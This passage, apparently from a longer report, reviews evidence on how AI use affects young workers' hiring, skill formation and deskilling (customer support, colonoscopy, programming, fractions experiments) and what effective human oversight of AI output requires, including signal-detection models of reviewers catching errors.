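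Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers, and firms did not dismiss young workers more often than before.

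Later figures are consistent with this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (Richardson, 2026) reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in jobs highly exposed to AI was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of decline. It also reports that among home health aides, whose work is hardly exposed to AI, the youngest workers have recently gained more jobs than older ones.

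Economists disagree about what caused the gap. Fortune (2026) lists critics' explanations, including higher interest rates, excessive hiring by technology firms before 2022, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap, but they give several reasons to suspect it did. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

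Education is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points once the researchers accounted for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt the job market for graduates, or the adjustment may hide part of AI's effect, since AI is good at much of what people learn at university.

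The pandemic also complicates the timing, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and part of their later decline only undid that boom. The researchers estimate that the relative position of young workers in these jobs fell about 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points returned it to its 2018 and 2019 level, and the other 17 took it below that level.

The gap may also be smaller nationally. From 2022 to 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll records but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists' summary of the research, adds that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the analysis is set up.

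Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who had stopped searching but still wanted a job. They found some sign that unemployment was higher where more jobs could be done remotely.

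These results can be consistent, because a graduate who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a less exposed occupation and never appear in the unemployment figures, but still miss the chance to learn programming from experienced colleagues. French data show a similar pattern of fewer openings without mass job losses. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that after 2022, permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but fewer contracts ended. Total employment did not differ noticeably between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

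The remote-work explanation is also partly about mentoring. If senior staff find it harder to teach people they rarely see, junior staff become less attractive to hire, whether or not AI can do their work.

Hiring of young people into AI-exposed jobs has probably weakened. AI is a plausible cause of some of the decline, but no one has a reliable estimate of how much. Payroll records also don't measure how much teaching juniors get. A firm that hires four juniors instead of five trains fewer future experts, but each of the four might get more attention from senior staff. To test Ide's mechanism, researchers would need to follow juniors to their new employers and find out whom they work with.

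### What customer support agents learned from AI

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, provides the best evidence that AI can replace some mentoring. They studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software company. The company gradually gave agents an assistant that read their text chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The assistant ran on a version of GPT-3 and had learned from the company's past chats which replies distinguished its best agents from the rest.

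Because agents got the assistant at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet. Access raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the less skilled and less experienced. With the assistant, agents with two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

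The AI assistant seems to have spread the best agents' habits, since weaker agents wrote more like strong ones after it arrived. The strong agents might have struggled to explain what they did differently, such as how soon they suggested a likely cause or how they calmed an angry customer. They didn't have to, because the model could find the patterns in thousands of chats.

The researchers used occasional software outages, when the assistant made no suggestions, to test whether the agents had learned anything or were only copying. During these outages, agents who had been using the assistant still finished their chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement was greater for those who had used it for longer, and it appeared mainly in those who had followed its suggestions closely. These agents had apparently picked up some of the skill.

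This is evidence that novices can learn from machines, at least for this kind of work. The outages were unplanned, so agents couldn't save easy chats for them. But the outages were short, and the result concerns speed. An agent who remembers a good reply and uses it during an outage may still be unable to tell when the assistant's next suggestion is wrong, and the study did not test this ability.

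It is also unclear where future good habits will come from. The assistant learned from the best agents' chats, but those agents gained little from using it. If they increasingly accept its suggestions, their chats will contain fewer new solutions for it to learn. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond ask whether companies should pay skilled workers for the examples they provide. Payment might help, but only while the company has workers skilled enough to provide them.

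### Which know-how a model can pass on

The customer support agents' know-how was tacit, but a model could learn it because the work left a complete record. The company had the full text of each chat and knew how quickly it ended and whether the problem was solved. Much programming leaves a similar record, but the Xerox technician who looked through the bad copies in a customer's bin left none. A model could also learn to diagnose machines from bad copies, but someone would first have to photograph thousands of them and note what had been wrong with each machine.

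To judge whether a model can teach a kind of know-how, it helps to ask whether the work leaves a record that connects what people did to how it turned out. This is a better guide than whether the know-how is tacit, which is a poor one.

AI models often lack local history, since people remember why a customer has unusual payment terms or why a spreadsheet has blank rows without writing it down. Models also have too few examples of very rare exceptions to learn from. In the customer support study, the assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which an individual agent had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the company's chats. A model can handle these better than any single colleague. It has no examples of a fault that is appearing for the first time, but it might work out the cause from general knowledge, and current models are far better at this than the one in the study.

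Knowing whom to ask depends partly on information in a company's files and partly on what people learn from each other. A model that can search the files can find who last worked on a contract, and the experiment at a European technology firm suggested that such tools can help colleagues find each other as well as replace them. But files rarely show that the person who wrote the contract is generous with beginners, or that another lawyer quietly fixed it. People learn such things by asking each other, and a junior who gets an answer from a model has less reason to ask.

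The payroll study is a crude test of the same distinction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored occupations on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, and on tacit knowledge, which they measured mainly by the experience and on-the-job training a job requires. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those with more tacit knowledge. Once they account for education, only the second pattern is significant. If firms value experience more as AI improves, they have more to lose when fewer people can gain it.

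A model also has advantages as a teacher. A junior can ask it to explain the same rule five times without annoying anyone, and it can adapt an example to the contract the junior is working on. Many seniors are busy and some teach badly, so a junior with an indifferent boss may well learn more with a good model than without one.

### Managers' practical judgement

Managing people depends heavily on know-how that is rarely written down. For example, a manager may have to decide whether to confront an underperforming employee this week or wait until after a family funeral, with no documented right answer to consult. Lindebaum and colleagues have published a theory of how generative AI might affect this kind of judgement, which they call "managerial phronesis", after the Greek word for practical wisdom. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026)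 summarises the theory.

The theory assumes that managers acquire practical wisdom by making decisions, living with the results and talking to the people affected. Managers under severe time pressure may ask a model what to do and skip most of this. They then ask fewer questions, hear fewer views and gradually become less able to judge a situation. Lindebaum and colleagues call this decline "epistemic de-skilling".

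The theory also describes how AI could have the opposite effect. A manager who must justify a decision to others can use a model to challenge assumptions and work through alternatives. When the model can't properly explain its advice, the manager has to supply the missing reasons, which improves the manager's judgement. The theory therefore predicts that AI will do more harm where managers are rushed and more good where they are accountable for their decisions.

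Lindebaum and colleagues did not measure any manager's judgement, so the theory can't establish that it is declining. Its account of improvement relies on managers noticing when a model's explanation is inadequate, but Jones and colleagues found that a model can persuade people to accept wrong answers. A manager may therefore find an inadequate explanation satisfying and see no gap to fill.

Researchers could test the theory by giving an AI model to some managers but not others, then comparing how well both groups later handle unfamiliar problems without it. The test would need to run for years, because a manager who waited until after the funeral may learn whether that was right only when the employee resigns or recovers.

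## How AI use affects the skills needed for checking

A senior lawyer who stopped drafting contracts years ago and a junior who never started can both approve the same bad clause from a model. So can a lawyer who knows what is wrong with such clauses but skims this one because the model is usually right. The client gets the same contract each time, but the causes differ:

- **Deskilling** is the loss through disuse of a skill a person once had.
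- **Never-skilling** is a beginner's failure to build a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it.
- **A passing drop in effort** leaves the skill intact. The person has got used to help and tries less hard when it is absent.

A single low score on a test without AI doesn't show whether someone stopped trying, is out of practice, or never learned the skill. How they recover is more informative. Someone who only stopped trying can do the work again as soon as they have a reason to, while someone who is out of practice needs time to get back into it and someone who never learned needs teaching. Few studies of AI and skill follow people long enough to observe how they recover.

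### A simple model of skill

Suppose a person's skill is a stock that drains a little every month and refills through practice:

skill next month = (1 − d) × skill this month + g × u

Here d is the share of skill lost each month, u is the share of work the person does unaided, and g is the skill gained in a month of entirely unaided work. If u stays the same, skill eventually settles at g × u ÷ d, where gains equal losses.

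If d is 5% and g is 5 points, someone who does everything unaided settles at 100 points, and someone who hands 80% of the work to AI settles at 20. The table shows how long it takes to reach these levels.

| Months | Expert who starts handing over 80% | Beginner who works unaided | Beginner who hands over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 89 | 14 | 3 |
| 12 | 63 | 46 | 9 |
| 36 | 33 | 84 | 17 |

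These numbers are invented and the formula isn't fitted to data, but they illustrate why the same habit can look harmless in an expert and serious in a beginner. After a year, each has 37 fewer points than they would have had without AI, but the expert still has most of the skill while the beginner has hardly any.

The formula also assumes that people learn nothing from work they do with AI. That is wrong for at least some jobs, since the customer support agents who had used an AI assistant stayed faster during outages. Studies of beginners disagree mainly about how much people learn from assisted work.

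### Endoscopists on days without AI

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying deskilling because clinics record what each procedure found and the same doctors often work both with and without AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detection device in late 2021. The device came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without it.

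The 19 expert endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. In the three months before the device arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in colonoscopies they did without it was 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the device caused the fall, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the same doctors missed but would previously have found.

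Other things changed at the same time, and the study had no comparison centres without AI. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the new patients may have differed in other ways. Detection also fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would happen by chance if those centres had started with a few unusually good months.

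The detection rate with the device switched on was 25.3%, but it should have been above 28.4% if the device helped and nothing else had changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would explain part of the fall without any loss of skill. Or the endoscopists may have become less thorough in all their colonoscopies, including those with AI. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

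Deskilling in the strict sense doesn't fit the timing well either. About half of the colonoscopies in the second period were unaided. If detection is proportional to skill, and skill fades by 5% a month without practice, halving the endoscopists' practice would lower detection by about 7% in three months. Detection actually fell by 21% relative to the earlier rate. For that to happen, skill would have to fade by about 17% a month without practice. It is hard to believe that endoscopists who have done the job for decades would lose half their skill in four months off.

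If the device did cause the fall, a drop in attention is therefore the more likely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such support may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using a detection device. They had no record of how long the endoscopists in their own study spent inspecting the bowel, which would have been a useful sign of effort.

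### What happened in Norway and Japan

A lapse of attention should pass once the AI device is permanently removed. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without a device, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted how many of 5,013 colonoscopies found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

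| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the device was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced group's apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopist had done each colonoscopy. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any deskilling may be temporary.

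The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they don't rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The measures also differ, because Budzyń and colleagues counted small adenomas that Pedersen and colleagues left out.

The Norwegian results provide less evidence about beginners. The less experienced endoscopists had already done at least 100 colonoscopies when the study began, and they might have been expected to improve during the roughly 17 months between its first and last phases. Their unaided detection rate stayed roughly flat, which could mean that the device held them back. Only a comparison with a group that trained without the device could settle this, and the study had no such group. Three of the seven also did 25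 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The longest study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed one centre in Japan from 2021 to 2023, with detection devices in half of its endoscopy rooms. It compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with the device with 2,356 similar ones done without it, excluding those done by novices. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the device arrived improved over time, even in rooms without it. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change when working without it.

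An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also warned that the study covered a single centre and that developers of the device were on the research team.

In the same data, two British doctors noticed that endoscopists had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without the device (Henry and East, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*). They suggested that the device distracts doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. Okumura and colleagues (2026, *Reply to Henry and East*) answered that the numbers were small, with 31 cancers found without the device and 16 with it. The cancers also averaged about 2 cm across, so a doctor would be unlikely to need a device to see them. Okumura and colleagues thought it more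 likely that the two groups of patients had differed in ways nobody measured.

That is a reasonable defence of the device, but it makes the study somewhat less reassuring about skill. If patients with more to find tended to end up in the rooms without AI, that might be why the unaided detection rate held up. Okumura and colleagues agree that their result needs cautious interpretation.

On this evidence, experienced endoscopists seem unlikely to lose skill quickly and permanently, but a temporary lapse of attention remains quite possible. A slow loss of skill is harder to rule out. The Polish and Japanese endoscopists still did about half of the colonoscopies in these studies without AI, which is a lot of practice in the skill formula. The Norwegians used the device throughout the middle phase, but mostly for only 100 to 300 procedures each. None of the three studies followed doctors who used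 AI for every procedure for years, the way many office workers may come to use a chatbot for their work.

### Accountants and pilots

Older kinds of automation have been in use long enough to show effects that develop more slowly. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that had long relied on software to manage its clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the accountants found they could no longer do the task properly themselves. They had also become less careful about assessing the software's output, and neither they nor their managers had noticed the decline while the software was in use.

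This is a case study of one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before they started using the software. Some may never have learned the task, which would make this partly a case of never-skilling. But the accountants' work is closer to ordinary office work than colonoscopy is. The case also shows how a firm can fail to notice a missing skill for years, because the software keeps producing finished work.

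Airline pilots seem to have kept some skills and lost others. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues as evidence that flying skills, especially cognitive ones, fade when pilots rarely practise them. Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising instrument failures.

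Recognising a failed instrument is a checking skill. If the pattern holds elsewhere, people who supervise automation may keep the physical skills of a job longer than the understanding they need to notice when something is wrong. The study has the same weakness as the one on accountants, since it did not test the pilots before they got used to automation.

### Programmers who learned a new tool with AI

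Never-skilling is easier to test than deskilling, because researchers can choose a skill that no participant has yet. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

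Participants who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, compared with about 67% for those who had not. (The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not finish significantly faster, although everyone in it completed the second task within the 35-minute limit and four people in the other group did not.

The participants were mostly experienced programmers who were new to Trio, although press accounts have described them as mostly junior. The paper's table lists 29 of the 52 as having coded for at least seven years, 19 for four to six years and only four for one to three years. The experiment is therefore evidence that experienced people can fail to pick up a new skill when AI does the work, and weaker evidence about how someone learns a profession from scratch.

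The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had more errors to deal with. They typically ran into three during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI, and had to work out the cause themselves. However, the comparison between question types wasn't planned in advance, and with so few participants, the result could easily change if the study were repeated.

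Not everyone who used AI learned little. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they had used it:

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
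| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are very small, and the highest-scoring one had only two people. Participants also chose their own approach, and better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the people who kept asking AI to find and fix their mistakes scored lowest and took longest. Using the model as a second check may have kept them from learning to check for themselves.

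Several participants in the AI group later wished they had paid more attention, and one described themselves as "lazy". Shen held an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works for the company, which sells AI coding tools, so they had no obvious commercial reason to look for this result. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. The experiment also didn't include help from a person, and a programmer who copied a colleague's solution might have learned just as little. For workplaces where people now ask a model instead of a colleague, the comparison between those two kinds of help matters most.

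### Giving up sooner

A low score after using AI can mean that someone didn't learn or that they didn't try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate the two by letting people skip problems. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and some participants had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had had access to AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

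The first experiment had a flaw that probably exaggerated the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants who were working alone but not those who had got the answers from AI. A second experiment with 585 people avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The gap was much smaller, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the problems and the others 77%. Those who had used AI skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be chance.

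Results again varied with how people had used AI. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. These groups had done about equally well on the initial test, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions to begin with, though they may have been less interested.

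People who had asked the AI for answers solved 12 percentage points fewer problems than those without AI. About half of that gap came from skipping, as they skipped 6 points more problems and got 6 points more wrong. Some of the wrong answers may also reflect a lack of effort, since participants weren't paid for correct answers. People also don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. These experiments are therefore mainly evidence of missed practice and reduced effort, and provide little evidence about deskilling. At work, where mistakes have consequences, people might try harder once the AI was gone.

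Online experiments of this type also depend on people following instructions. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to ensure compliance. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI, and anyone who ignored this would have reduced the difference between the groups.

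### When AI teaches

Some experiments have found the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had previously been given access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later, so it didn't come only from what people had just read. The gain was concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had used it to write text lost their advantage when they no longer had access to it.

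Other trials in Fan's review fit this. In one by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. In another trial, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy. They did the work themselves, with an AI model as a second checker that evaluated them and gave guidance, and improved by almost a full standard deviation.

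The skill formula can include this by counting what people learn from assisted work:

skill next month = (1 − d) × skill this month + g × u + h × (1 − u)

Here h is the skill someone gains in a month of working entirely with AI. If h is zero, the table for experts and beginners is unchanged. If h is larger than g, beginners learn faster with AI than alone. The experiments suggest that h is close to zero for people who ask for answers and may exceed g for those who ask for explanations, though people mostly chose for themselves which to ask for. The value of h may also differ between schools and offices, because a student has time set aside for learning, while an employee with a deadline has good reason to take the answer and move on.

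Managers will find it hard to tell which of these is happening. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could pay for hints. Final accuracy did not differ between those who had been offered hints and those who had not, although the group with the cheapest hints ended up slower. But when the researchers predicted people's unaided performance from their results in the middle period, they overestimated those who had used hints and underestimated those who had not. A manager who judges juniors by the work they produce with AI would make the same mistake.

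### Whether anyone tested error detection

Doing a task and spotting an error in someone else's work are different skills. A reader can notice that a report contradicts itself without being able to write one, and a good programmer may read a colleague's code carelessly. Oversight depends on spotting errors, but Liu and colleagues measured only whether people could solve problems themselves. Endoscopists look for polyps, which are easy to miss, but finding a polyp is different from finding a mistake in a model's output. Of the experiments on beginners described so far, Shen and Tamkin's came closest to testing whether people can spot errors, but its debugging questions were only one part of a single quiz.

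Trattner's paper is about a skill much closer to oversight, judging whether a claim is true. It defines "epistemic transfer" as the effect of checking claims with AI on how well someone later judges new claims without it. Trattner separates this from the benefit of having the tool at hand. Suppose people get 90% of claims right with AI and 70% without it. The difference shows that the tool helps, but not that using it has made anyone worse at judging claims alone. To test for that harm, researchers need to know how people would have done if they had spent the same time practising another way. If a group that practised without AI also gets 70%, AI use has done no harm relative to that practice. If that group gets 80%, the AI users have learned less, even if they are no worse than when they started.

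Few studies meet this standard. Trattner describes one by Rani and colleagues, in which people discussed doubtful claims with an AI model over four weeks. They judged claims more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before getting help in each session did not detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using the AI fell from week to week. This fall is consistent with the decline that critics of AI fear, but everyone in the study used AI, so boredom or harder claims could also explain it.

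Trattner also reports some results from a larger experiment with 552 American adults. Some saw an AI model's verdict on each claim before giving their own, while others had to look at the evidence and commit to a judgement first. About eight days later, 474 participants returned to judge 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. Those who had been made to judge first did, if anything, slightly worse, but the result was too uncertain to establish a difference in either direction.

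The assistant in that experiment was always right, so, as Trattner notes, the experiment could not test whether people had learned when to doubt an assistant that makes mistakes, which is the skill a human checker needs. A suitable study would give staff a set of AI outputs with planted errors, let some of them use AI at work for several months while others carried on without it, and then test both groups again with new errors. None of the studies described here did this, so it is an inference that people with weaker unaided skills will miss more of a model's mistakes. The inference is plausible because people with relevant knowledge generally resisted bad advice better in the advice-taking experiments, but nobody knows how large the effect is.

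### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few people mind that accountants no longer do long division, and some would say the same of any task a model now does reliably. Keeping up an unused skill takes time that staff could spend on useful work. Trattner accepts that a calculator can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic.

But this argument applies only to skills that people don't need for checking. An accountant who has forgotten long division can still notice that a total is ten times too large, because that takes a rough sense of what the total should be. If the accountant loses that sense too, they will miss the error. Shen and Tamkin made a similar distinction in their quiz. They left out questions on writing code, partly because remembering exact syntax matters less when AI can supply it. They kept questions on reading code, debugging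 and the library's concepts, because people need these to supervise what AI writes.

It is less clear whether people can keep the skills for checking once they stop doing the work. Shen and Tamkin's results are somewhat encouraging. The two people who let AI write the code and then asked questions about it scored highest on the quiz. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, so the typing itself seems to have no value. But people who worked without AI probably learned to debug by fixing their own mistakes, and someone who only reads finished code makes fewer mistakes to learn from. The pilots are also a reason for concern, since they could still fly by hand but had trouble noticing a failed instrument.

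The skills needed for checking also depend on what the model gets wrong. When models often invented legal citations, the useful skill was looking up a case. As those errors become rarer, the remaining ones are more likely to be errors of judgement, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. To catch these, a lawyer has to understand the law about as well as someone who could have written the brief. A firm that lets a skill lapse because the model rarely fails at it may find that the remaining failures take the most skill to catch.

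## What a competent human check on AI output requires

An organisation's capacity for human oversight includes attention, time and authority as well as skill. A lawyer skilled enough to catch a model's worst mistakes can still let them through if they have only ninety seconds for each contract, see only a summary of it, or have no power to hold it back.

Suppose the accountant who once asked a colleague about a customer's deposit now only approves deposit entries made by a model. The model books one deposit as revenue before the company has delivered anything. To catch this, the accountant has to know the rule about deposits, be able to see that the company hasn't delivered, and be paying attention when the entry comes up, with time to look into it and the authority to reject it. If any of these is missing, the error will probably stay in the accounts with a person's approval on it.

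### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, reduce such requirements to four. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would prevent it.
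- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their mind on the task.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk.

Epistemic access includes both the accountant's knowledge of the rule and their ability to see the delivery record. Lack of time can undermine several conditions at once. An accountant who can't finish reading an entry doesn't know enough about it, and if the deadline for rejecting it passes before they finish, they also lose causal power.

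The overseer also needs real causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that the workplace ignores by default. The overseer can also have the wrong intentions without malice, for example if the accountant's bonus depends on closing the books by Friday. Making people answer for their decisions may help, but someone who has to write a report for every override may leave a doubtful entry alone.

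Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, an overseer who lacks the knowledge or power to prevent a harm isn't responsible for it, even if the company has put the overseer's name on the approval. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one. This doesn't establish that they oversaw the drone any worse, but someone who feels this way has little reason to look closely.

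A company cannot use these conditions to determine whether its accountant catches enough errors. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", since overseeing a factory robot and overseeing a university admissions tool require different amounts. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) instead consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The least demanding way to achieve this is for a person to take over when the system fails. Detecting errors in the system's output is more demanding. The most demanding way is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone, because then every correct output that the person spoils counts against them.

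Gaube and colleagues also define oversight as deliberate, so an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them. By that definition, an engineer who overhears two colleagues using last year's load figures isn't doing oversight. A company could therefore follow the whole framework without noticing that such accidental checks had stopped.

In the framework, the person who approves each output can share the burden with someone else who looks at many outputs together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. In the accountant's company, a controller who compares a month of deposits with the delivery records might find a pattern that nobody could see in a single entry.

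### Telling errors apart and being willing to object

A reviewer who starts missing more errors may have become worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or may have become less ready to object. Signal detection theory, a model used in psychology, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression of how wrong it is, and that the reviewer objects when this impression passes a threshold. Wrong outputs seem more wrong on average, but some right outputs seem more wrong than some wrong ones.

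The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs to which the reviewer objects, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs to which they object. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the reviewer can tell the two apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If a reviewer's impressions of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. A reviewer who objects at random has a d′ of 0.

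Suppose a reviewer used to catch 80% of a model's errors and now catches 60%, while their false alarm rate has fallen from 10% to 5%.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% |
| d′ | 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 | 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9 |

Sensitivity has fallen only a little. If it had stayed the same and the reviewer had just raised the threshold for objecting until false alarms dropped to 5%, the hit rate would have been 68%. So about 12 of the 20 lost percentage points come from objecting less readily, and the other 8 from being worse at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

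A reviewer may miss more errors because their skill has faded or because their threshold for objecting has shifted. Workload, trust in the model, or a manager's irritation at recent objections can shift the threshold, and training wouldn't change any of these. To tell the two causes apart, a company has to count groundless objections as well as missed errors. If it counts only missed errors, it will probably blame the whole loss on skill and send the reviewer for training. Even with both counts, a low d′ doesn't prove that skill has faded, because inattention and missing information also lower it.

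Changing the threshold for rejecting answers sometimes hardly helps. For example, the rejection rates in Shaw and Nave's first study give a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.6. At that level, participants would have had to reject about 59% of the chatbot's right answers to reject 80% of its wrong ones.

### Why rare errors get through

As a model improves, a sensible reviewer should object less often, because a doubtful-looking output is more likely to be right after all. The best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs:

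β = (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

best threshold = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ d′

The table shows what happens when a reviewer with a d′ of 2 always uses the best threshold, if missing an error is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is measured in standard deviations above the impression that an average correct output gives.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs |
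|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 42% | 1.4% | 6 |

The reviewer has the same skill in both rows and uses it as well as possible, but catches half as large a share of the errors when errors are rare. Fewer errors get through overall, so the lower catch rate isn't a failure in itself. However, a company can't assume its reviewers will still catch 84% of errors after it buys a better model.

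Real reviewers may do worse than this, because the rarity of errors can also lower their sensitivity. Paying less attention to a system that is nearly always right is reasonable, and Sterz and colleagues cite earlier research on the "learned carelessness" that may follow a period without bad outcomes. Reviewers who seldom meet an error also get little practice in recognising one. In laboratory search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. None of the studies described here has measured this effect in staff who review a language model's work, so its size in an office is unknown.

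### When output grows faster than attention

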